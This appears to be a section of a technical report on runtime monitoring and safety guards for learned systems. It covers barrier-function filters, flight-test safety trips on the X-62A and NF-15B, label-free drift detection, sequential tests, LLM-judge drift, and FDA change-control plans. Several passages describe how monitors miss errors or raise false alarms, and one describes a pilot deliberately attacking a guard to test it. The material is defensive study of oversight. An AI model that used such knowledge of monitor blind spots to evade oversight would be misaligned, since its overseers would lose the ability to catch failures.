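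The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269. Its current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains its principles. Engineers treat the output of an AI component as unassured even when its inputs are reliable. Separately certified conventional software monitors the component and switches to an assured fallback when necessary.

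### Safe sets and barrier functions

A system can obey every rule now and still be certain to break one soon. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in what they call the constraint set, but nothing can stop it in time. A safe set contains only states from which the system can go on obeying the rules. If *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, and the guard is working, then:

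*x*(*t*₀) in *C*S ⇒ *x*(*t*) in *C*S for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

For the truck, let *d* be the gap to a stationary obstacle and *v* the speed. Leaving out the delay, the safe set is:

*h*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*²/10 ≥ 0

The second term is the braking distance, so the gap must be at least 10 m at 10 m/s but only 2.5 m at 5 m/s. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant and a truck that starts in the safe set remains there until it stops.

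A Simplex switch does nothing until the truck is close to the edge of the safe set, then brakes fully. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. The function *h* qualifies if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The positive constant *α* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. *h* can fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at zero. For the truck, the condition limits the acceleration *a*:

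*a* ≤ 5*αh*/*v* − 5

With *α* = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap (m) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* (m) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | 15 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

At 50 m the limit is far beyond what a truck can do, so the safety filter doesn't restrict the learned controller. At 20 m the truck can no longer speed up, and at 10 m it has to brake fully. When the controller's command exceeds the limit, the filter sends the nearest permitted command instead.

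An aircraft has too many variables for a formula this simple. Instead, its monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position many times a second, and check that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a known safe state, such as a steady circle. Hobbs and colleagues caution that these forecasts may become less accurate further into the future.

No method is best for every machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that barrier-function filters can switch rapidly back and forth and need a lot of computation, while designs that blend two controllers are hard to verify. It recommends Simplex for machines with limited computing power and little time to react.

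### What the guarantee assumes

The truck will not hit a stationary obstacle, provided that:

- it starts in the safe set;
- the brakes and the delay are no worse than in the model;
- the measurements of distance and speed are within the stated error;
- the monitor, switch and backup all work, and the learned controller cannot bypass them.

If rain halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a truck that starts responding 15 m from the obstacle hits it at about 7 m/s. Engineers could design for the wet road from the start, but stronger guarantees often make a machine less useful, and here the monitor would have to act at 25 m even on dry days.

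The learned component can also affect the risk through how often it triggers the backup. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 uses. If version 1 of the controller triggers it once in 1,000 hours, the truck has an unprotected emergency about once in 10 million hours. If version 2 triggers it every hour, the truck has one about once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often with the same safety layer. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against treating runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

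### The X-15 crash

Some aircraft adjusted their own controls in flight long before modern neural networks existed. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew from 1959 to 1968. The third X-15 had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which automatically changed its gains, the settings that determine how strongly the control surfaces respond. It had no neural network, but it raised the same problem, because its behaviour depended on what had happened earlier in the flight.

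On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The accident began with an electrical disturbance, not with the adaptive system. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a scientific experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Nobody had tested the experiment for flight conditions, because it did not count as flight-critical. Warning lights came on and Adams reported them, but ground control kept telling him he was on course. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin nearly three minutes after the arcing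 began.

The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go. Engineers already knew the MH-96 could do this at or near maximum gain. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillations began, and Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the forces they produced.

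Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control earlier in the flight, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. The safeguard therefore depended on an overworked pilot remembering a step. An independent monitor could have disconnected the MH-96 as soon as the surfaces started to oscillate, although Adams would still have had to recover from the dive.

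An adaptive control system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### Neural networks that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural networks changed their weights during flight to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how the team simulated damage by locking one side of the horizontal tail or by changing how the canards (small wings near the front) responded. When the aircraft's response differed from the control system's target, the networks adjusted their weights to reduce the error.

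The learning software ran on a single research computer, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical computers, which had backups. The main monitor, the floating limiter, had to let the networks make large corrections for real damage but stop sudden dangerous commands. It used a window that followed the networks' output at a limited speed, inside fixed outer limits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the window extends 2 units either side of its centre, the centre can move by 1 unit a second, and the outer limits are at 10 units. A network can raise its command from 0 to 8 over ten seconds without interference. If it jumps straight to 8, the limiter passes on only 2 at first and then lets the command rise by 1 unit a second. The monitor disconnects the research system if the command stays at the edge of the window for too long, or immediately if the command goes beyond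 10. None of these rules depends on what the network has learned.

The limiter caused no unnecessary disconnections in normal flying, and a few disconnections in aggressive flying. But a safety layer can keep a learned component from doing something drastic without making it useful, and the aircraft can still be harder to fly. With one side of the tail locked, one pilot rated fine sideways control in formation at 7 with the networks on, compared with 4 overall with them off, on a scale where higher numbers are worse. The other pilot gave a rating of 3 either way.

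In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports better results from tests with more severe canard failures. In the worst failure flown with the networks on, learning raised the phase margin from 17° to 46°. The phase margin measures how much extra lag a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a demanding test manoeuvre, and one reached the limit the engineers had set for it. The extra learning made the aircraft follow its intended response more closely but reduced another stability margin, and Bosworth warns that it could eventually have set off vibrations in the structure. The networks had no measurement of stability margin, so they could not learn to protect it. The fixed limits on the weights were therefore important, much like the safe boxes of weights in the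 research on provably safe updates.

The team also wanted an onboard monitor for the forces on the airframe, but the computer did not have enough memory, and in retrospect the model of the forces was not accurate enough either. The team relied on a safety margin instead, flying only manoeuvres in which the predicted forces stayed within 70% of the design limit. The measured forces mostly stayed within that level too, with a few peaks of 84% on the ailerons.

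### Learned air-combat software on the X-62A

The best-documented case of fast-changing learned software behind a fixed safety layer is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting it be flown by AI agents that had learned air combat by trial and error in simulation. In September 2023 one of them fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

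The aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, it monitors over 200 limits, and the Air Force left it unchanged when upgrading the computers for machine learning. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the software at any time.

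This arrangement made rapid change possible. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting its team update an agent and fly it again within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers sometimes loaded agents after take-off. It differs from Kohler on the 21 flights, which it counts as those before the dogfights began.

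The safety pilots did not have to take control from the AI in the dogfights or in the earlier flights. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the agents. Even if all 21 flights had used the same agent, zero interventions would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The agents also changed frequently, which makes the flights even harder to combine, and the pilots' record excludes any automatic trips. Engineers trained the agents beforehand and replaced one with another, so these trials are evidence about versioned updates.

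A later experiment on the same aircraft tested a guard more directly, by having someone try to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a guard based on barrier functions and asked a human pilot to attack its limits. The guard blended the pilot's command *k*d with a backup turn *k*b:

*k* = (1 − *λ*)*k*d + *λk*b, where *λ* = *e*^(−*β* max(0, *h*))

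Here *h* measures how far the aircraft is inside the safe set, and *β* sets how late the guard takes over. With *β* = 1, the guard has 5% of the control at *h* = 3, 37% at *h* = 1 and all of it at *h* = 0.

In five flights in September 2024, the guard completed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and out of a restricted area while the pilot tried to roll towards it. The force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

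A hostile pilot is a good stand-in for a learned controller that has gone wrong, but these flights did not include a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related guard over a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. The guard prevented collisions and kept the aircraft out of forbidden areas.

### Mistakes in perception

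All these guards rely on measurements of the machine's own state and surroundings. If the port truck's monitor gets the gap from the same learned camera system that steers the truck, it will miss any pedestrian the camera system misses. It will then calculate that the road is clear and do nothing. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the measurements are accurate.

The X-62A flights do not answer this objection. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) describes an upgrade that will let researchers test how AI agents use several kinds of sensor.

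One solution is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that measures distance without any learned software. Suppose the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the radar one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in 100,000. But if it rains 5% of the time and three-quarters of each sensor's misses happen in rain, both miss about one in 9,000. That is still much better than the camera alone, but engineers have to measure how often the two sensors fail together.

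A monitor can also check whether an image is good enough to use. In a flight simulator, He and Schumann compared two networks that use camera images to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. They tested both with a patch of dirt on the camera lens. The first network was better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor uses simple code to measure how blurred an image is, and can switch to the other network or to a conventional fallback. Under one of their rules, the monitor changes networks only after the image has been poor for ten seconds. This avoids constant switching, but it leaves the first network steering with poor images during that time.

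This kind of guard is less independent of the learned component than a braking rule is. He and Schumann had to identify the conditions in which each network performs well before they could write the switching rules. If developers retrain a network, those conditions may change, and the rules must then change too. An image-quality check also cannot help when the network is wrong about a clear image.

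For the patrol ship's camera, that is the most serious case. A grey ferry in bright sunshine gives a sharp image, so a rule about blur or distance won't catch the error if the camera labels it "military". Many civilian ships broadcast their identity by radio, so a fixed rule could warn the officer whenever the camera's label conflicts with a broadcast. But small fishing boats may have no transmitter, and a warship can broadcast a false identity.

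Where no independent check exists, engineers can restrict where the system operates or what its output can do. A fence that keeps people out of the truck's lane makes a missed pedestrian much less likely. A position-based limit, like the one in the X-62A tests, can keep a machine inside such an area without interpreting images, but it needs reliable position data. On the ship, a fixed rule could switch off the labels outside the waters covered by the tests and prevent any label from triggering a weapon or a warning shot by itself. The network would still mislabel the grey ferry, but the label could only mislead an officer, who might have time to check through binoculars.

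## How can a change in behaviour be detected in use?

A fixed safety layer can limit the harm from a wrong label, but someone still has to notice when the ship's camera starts mislabelling more images. If the camera labels a ferry as a warship, its output looks the same as it would for a real warship. To detect the change, the developers need the correct labels for some of the images, or a warning sign that does not depend on those labels.

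### What a monitor can see without labels

A label here means the correct answer for an image, which a person usually has to supply. Whether a monitor needs labels depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its settings | An officer lowers the threshold to 0.6 | Yes |
| The inputs | The ship meets more grey vessels | Yes, but not whether errors have increased |
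| The relation between input and correct answer | A navy sells grey patrol boats to a salvage company | No, unless the inputs change too |

Changes in the model are the easiest to find. Developers can compare the installed weights and settings with the tested ones, or run the same stored images every day and look for different outputs.

To detect a change in the inputs, many companies use the population stability index. It sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's old share *b* with its new share *a*:

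PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) ln(*a*/*b*)

If grey vessels rise from 10% of the images to 30%, the index is 0.2 ln(3) − 0.2 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that a common rule treats anything above 0.2 as drift. But the index does not show whether the camera handles grey vessels badly. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs gave a highly significant result, though none of the changes mattered in practice.

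Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the salvage company leaves its patrol boats grey, the camera receives the same images as before and gives the same labels, but those labels are now wrong. Solozobov simulated this with 1.37 million loans by changing the outcomes but not the borrowers' data. All four of his label-free measures necessarily changed by exactly zero, because they don't use the outcomes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that if only the relation changes, scores that estimate a model's error from its inputs cannot detect it better than chance. When the inputs change as well, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls mixture drift, a label-free monitor can at least detect that something has changed.

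Some label-free monitors try to estimate a model's errors directly. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to recognise cases that the first was likely to get badly wrong, and raised an alarm when such cases became more common. They tested this on models that used US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's 2014 data and then run on data from other states and years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee assumes that the second model does not start to flag more of the cases that the first handles well, which cannot be checked in use without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models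 instead. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied between runs.

### A test that can be checked at any time

If the developers have labels, they can count the model's errors, but they also have to decide when to check. Each time they repeat an ordinary statistical test, the overall chance of a wrong result grows, as it does over a series of updates. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that someone who runs a test at the 5% level every day for a year will almost certainly get a false alarm, even if the model stays stable.

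A sequential test avoids this problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the system is still within its limit. For the vessel classifier, the monitor starts with a score of 1. Whenever someone labels an image of a civilian vessel, it multiplies the score by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the classifier's result at an error rate of 3% divided by its probability at 1%. An error multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

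If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long the game lasts. This is an example of Ville's inequality. The developers can therefore check the score after every label and raise an alarm if it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

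The price of this freedom is a delay. If the error rate rises to 3%, each labelled image adds on average this much to the logarithm of the score:

0.03 ln(3) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.013

The threshold is ln(100), or about 4.6, so the monitor needs about 350 labelled images. If people label one image in fifty, the camera must take 17,500 images to supply them. A ship that photographs 100 different civilian vessels a day would need nearly six months to take that many, and the camera would mislabel about 525 vessels in that time. Labelling every image would reduce the delay to three or four days. A larger rise in the error rate can be detected with fewer images. At an error rate of 10%, the same test needs about 50 labelled images, or 2,500 images in all if people label one in fifty.

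A long quiet period makes this simple test slower. While the error rate stays at 1%, the logarithm of the test's score falls by about 0.009 per label. After 10,000 labels it is about −92, and the monitor would need more than 7,000 further labels to detect a rise to 3%. Farran solves this by starting a new test at every case and adding up the scores, with a weight of 1/(*τ*(*τ* + 1)) for the test that starts at case *τ*. The weights add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. In the vessel example, the test that starts when the error rate rises would need about 1,750 labels.

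Machine-made labels can make up for some of the missing human ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the images that people do not, then use the human labels to correct its bias. Suppose people label 200 of 10,000 images and find that the camera is wrong on 3.5% of them. Using the second model's labels, the camera's error rate is 2.5% on the same 200 images and 2.0% on the other 9,800. The corrected estimate is 2.0 + (3.5 − 2.5) = 3.0%. This method is unbiased even if the second model is poor, and it keeps the limit on false alarms. But it will not shorten the delay much if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the camera.

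### How such monitors perform

Farran's own monitor, PITMonitor, checks whether the probabilities that a model gives still match the outcomes as well as they did before. He compared it with seven older detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The results for three of the detectors were:

| Detector | False alarms | Average delay, sudden change | Gradual change | Change that spreads from a small region |
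|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

The 2007 detector ADWIN did better than the new monitor in every column, but its guarantee covers only a single window of data, so false alarms can accumulate in a longer stream. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, although Farran ran them with their default settings, and careful tuning might improve their results.

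An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors together. One checks only the inputs, while the main one measures how unusual the model's errors are. When the inputs shift, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and it raises no alarm if it can adjust in this way. An alarm from both monitors suggests that the inputs have changed too much for this adjustment, and an alarm from the main one alone suggests concept drift. On three datasets, with false alarms limited to 1%, *WATCH* detected concept drift after 115 to 192 cases on average, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracks the errors directly. These figures assume that every case has a label. If only one image in fifty were labelled, it would take 5,750 images to get 115 labelled cases.

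Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two kinds of change in models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, early repayments rise everywhere, and the model may still rank the loans correctly. In Xu's formula, a loan with score *θ* has log-odds of early repayment *α* + *βθ*, where *α* is the general level and *β* is the strength of the relation between score and outcome. Suppose exactly one of two loans, A and B, is repaid early this month. The odds that it was A are:

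e^(*β*(*θ*A − *θ*B))

The level *α* has cancelled out. By looking at which loans borrowers repaid, and ignoring how many, the monitor can test *β* alone.

Xu followed two models on real American loans from January 2016 onward, one frozen in 2015 and one retrained every January. The monitor for the general level raised an alarm for both in January 2018. A test for whether *β* had fallen below a fixed limit never raised an alarm, but a more sensitive rule detected a weaker relation in the frozen model in April 2018 and a stronger one in the retrained model in August 2019. In simulations with a constant *β*, this rule raised alarms in at most about 4% of runs, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

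However, nobody knows when the real relation changed, so nobody can calculate the delay. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because it is often infeasible to check whether a detected drift was real. Better classifier performance does not prove that the detector works, because a detector that raises many alarms may help only because each alarm leads to retraining on more recent data.

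### When the guarantee does not hold

The mathematical limits on false alarms depend on assumptions that real data may break. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor on forecasts of weather, traffic and electricity data. The forecasting models were frozen, but a small add-on learned continuously to correct them. The monitor's 5% limit on false alarms applies when the order of the cases carries no information. At most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm on artificial data that met this condition, compared with all 135 runs on the real data.

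Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, since the data came from the real world. But when Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. It was tracking the errors of an add-on that was still learning, and this feedback alone violated the assumption. A monitor for online adaptation will probably have the same problem.

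The automatic response to the alarms then made things worse, because each alarm made the add-on adapt faster. During one bad stretch of weather data, repeated alarms kept it adapting quickly, and at the worst moment its error was about 12 times that of the same system without a monitor. On the ship, it would be safer for an alarm to alert a person or restore a saved version than to speed up learning.

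The vessel monitor relies on the assumption that the chance of an error on the next labelled image never exceeds 1%, whatever came before. A foggy month with an error rate of 4% would violate this assumption, even if the average over the year stayed below 1%. The resulting alarm would correctly indicate that the error rate was above 1% that month, but would wrongly suggest that the yearly average was too.

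### When the source of the labels changes

An apparent rise in errors can also come from a change in how answers are scored. Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to score another's answers, and the judge's supplier may update it without notice. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps 200 old answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge scores one of the old ones again. A change in the product cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them points to a change in the judge.

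Li tested this with a real switch between judges, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset, after a median of 498 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on another, after a median of 555. It raised false alarms in about 3% of streams with no change. An ordinary test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of such streams on the first dataset and 67% on the second.

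The monitor needs enough old answers to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. In one test, it had only 50 old answers and re-scored one for every 20 new answers. When the judge was made artificially harsher, the product appeared to get worse before the monitor detected the change in the judge. The monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. The ship's developers could use the same method with human analysts by mixing images with known answers into their work.

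### The US Navy's deck-tracking prototype

An early attempt to combine monitoring with retraining came from the US Navy. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for automatic tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. It uses several small networks and a manager that weights each network's answer by its estimated reliability.

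The monitor includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Another part of the monitor tracks the networks' confidence and reruns a fixed test set to check for catastrophic forgetting. It can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.

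The retrainer keeps two sets of weights for each network, one in reserve and one that learns. The learning set replaces the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the current set fails them or performs worse. A person must also approve the change, unless the operator has switched off this requirement. A certifier would use simulated future data to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements.

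The team tested the design on rotated images of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than a ship's deck. They trained one classifier on 80 images of digits turned by up to 10 degrees. It got 100% right at 10–20 degrees but only 22% at 90–120 degrees, where guessing would give about 10%. The autoencoder's error grew as the digits turned further from its training angles, so the error could be used to detect the change in the inputs without labels. This kind of monitor could still miss some mistakes. A 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9, so the classifier might label it a 9 while the autoencoder's error stays low.

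Retraining had mixed results. In one set of trials, the digits rotated a further 10 degrees at each step, and retraining made no significant difference. In another, they rotated 5–20 degrees at a time, and retraining kept the system accurate well outside its original range, as long as it replaced old data quickly. Goodman and colleagues describe the data as changing quickly in the first set and slowly in the second, but the rates they give overlap, so speed may not fully explain the difference. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

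In the second set, the monitor correctly raised an alarm at 50–60 degrees for the versions that did not retrain or that replaced old data slowly. It estimated performance from the networks' confidence, which tracked accuracy in these trials but might not do so elsewhere. The retrainer uses images that the system labelled confidently, so a confident mistake could enter its training data. The team did not test the prediction and certification parts, which would have to show that the system will remain safe as it changes.

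### Monitoring mechanisms inside the model

Another proposal is to monitor the mechanisms inside a model instead of its inputs and outputs. In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests checking whether the parts of a language model that make it refuse harmful requests survive each update. If researchers knew the 50 features responsible for refusals, checking them after every batch of updates would take less work than testing huge numbers of prompts. It might also give an early warning, because the features might weaken before the model's answers changed. Barez acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet, because current methods describe a model at one moment.

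Grokking offers some evidence that early warning is possible. The wave algorithm grew long before test accuracy rose, but researchers could measure this growth only in hindsight.

For language models, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features from a long list, and many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas. *From Weights to Features* (2026) trains one on the original model, freezes it, and uses it as a fixed measuring scale while the model learns new tasks. The drift of feature *i* is the average, over a set of texts *x*, of:

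|*f*ᵢ(*x*; *w*′) − *f*ᵢ(*x*; *w*)|

Here *w* and *w*′ are the old and new weights, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of the feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, as it trains on four tasks. Because the autoencoder stays fixed, any change in its readings must come from the model. But the autoencoder lists only features of the original model, so it may describe a new mechanism badly or miss it.

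*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) tracked features in BERT, an older language model, and found that the early layers changed relatively little during fine-tuning. If other models behave the same way, a monitor might concentrate on the later layers.

A model's behaviour can also change before its internal representations, or features, do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in the features. It analyses a simplified model in which the features stay fixed and training changes only the last step, which turns features into predictions. In this model, a monitor that measured only feature drift would detect no change, even if the predictions changed.

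A monitor that checks only the values of features would also miss the change in the simple vessel classifier from the example of catastrophic forgetting. The officer's corrections changed only the weight for "grey", so the features "grey" and "carries nets" kept their old values on every image even though some of the labels changed. To detect this, the monitor would have to check how the network uses its features as well, for example by deleting one and measuring the effect on the output.

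Even a perfect monitor of this kind would detect only changes in the model. A frozen network that labels the salvage company's boats as military still has all its original mechanisms, and only someone who knows who owns the boats can tell that the label is wrong.

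## What do civilian regulators allow to change after approval?

When a monitor shows that a learned system has got worse, the developer can retrain it, but in a regulated industry they may need permission to release the retrained version. The FDA can give this permission in advance for medical device changes that the manufacturer has described. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI systems in many industries, has a similar rule that does not apply yet. Aviation regulators expect developers to freeze a model before approval and to show that each new version is safe.

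| | US medical devices | Aviation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the same purpose | No new application if the change follows an authorised plan | New safety evidence for each version | No new assessment if the provider planned the change at the start, or if the system still complies |
| New purpose | New application | New approval | Usually a new assessment |
| Learning during use | Possible within a plan | No established route to approval | Possible if planned, with safeguards against feedback loops |

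### Change plans for medical devices

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again. For a learned system, this could mean a new application after every retraining.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a legal basis for approving some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts of the 2024 edition:

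- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks before anyone has seen the results.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination with the others.

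A plan can cover changes that improve performance, add new sources of the same kind of input, add a few new inputs, or improve results for a particular group of existing patients. The device must keep its intended use.

In one of the FDA's invented examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. But if retraining also enables the model to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no tests for it.

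A manufacturer must make an agreed change by the agreed method. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different source of correct answers from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new authorisation, even though its plan listed the change. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that has a plan must follow it. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

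The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original helps limit bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer must not release it. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception needs care, since each retest gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

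The FDA does not rule out online adaptation. A plan must state whether a person or the software will implement each change, and whether all devices will change in the same way. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same requirements in its summary of the current edition. Updates may be yearly or continuous, and may differ between hospitals or even patients.

The FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic updates. It warns that devices that update automatically are more complex, suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the updates can change, and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. A safe box of weights could be one such boundary, although the guidance does not mention this method. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised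 plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, is an example of a device with such a plan. It analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the device's output as additional information for doctors deciding whether to refer a patient.

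The FDA first authorised Fibresolve in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) states that this authorisation included the change plan. However, the FDA's database lists a separate clearance, dated 7 November 2025, for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", short for "predetermined change control plan". IMVARIA had applied for this clearance just over four months earlier. The FDA's letter confirms that the clearance covers the plan.

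Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The system combines the two networks' results, but uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing.

The protocol required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to show that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients:

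| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both ranges lie well above −10, so version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better than version 1 is weak. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Another 29 patients had no vital capacity measurement, so the system used version 1 for them and the results could not differ. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well.

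The 10-point limit is also generous. With a large enough sample, a version that missed nine more of every 100 patients with the disease could pass, as long as its sensitivity stayed above 30%. The fixed minimum prevents a series of small losses from continuing indefinitely.

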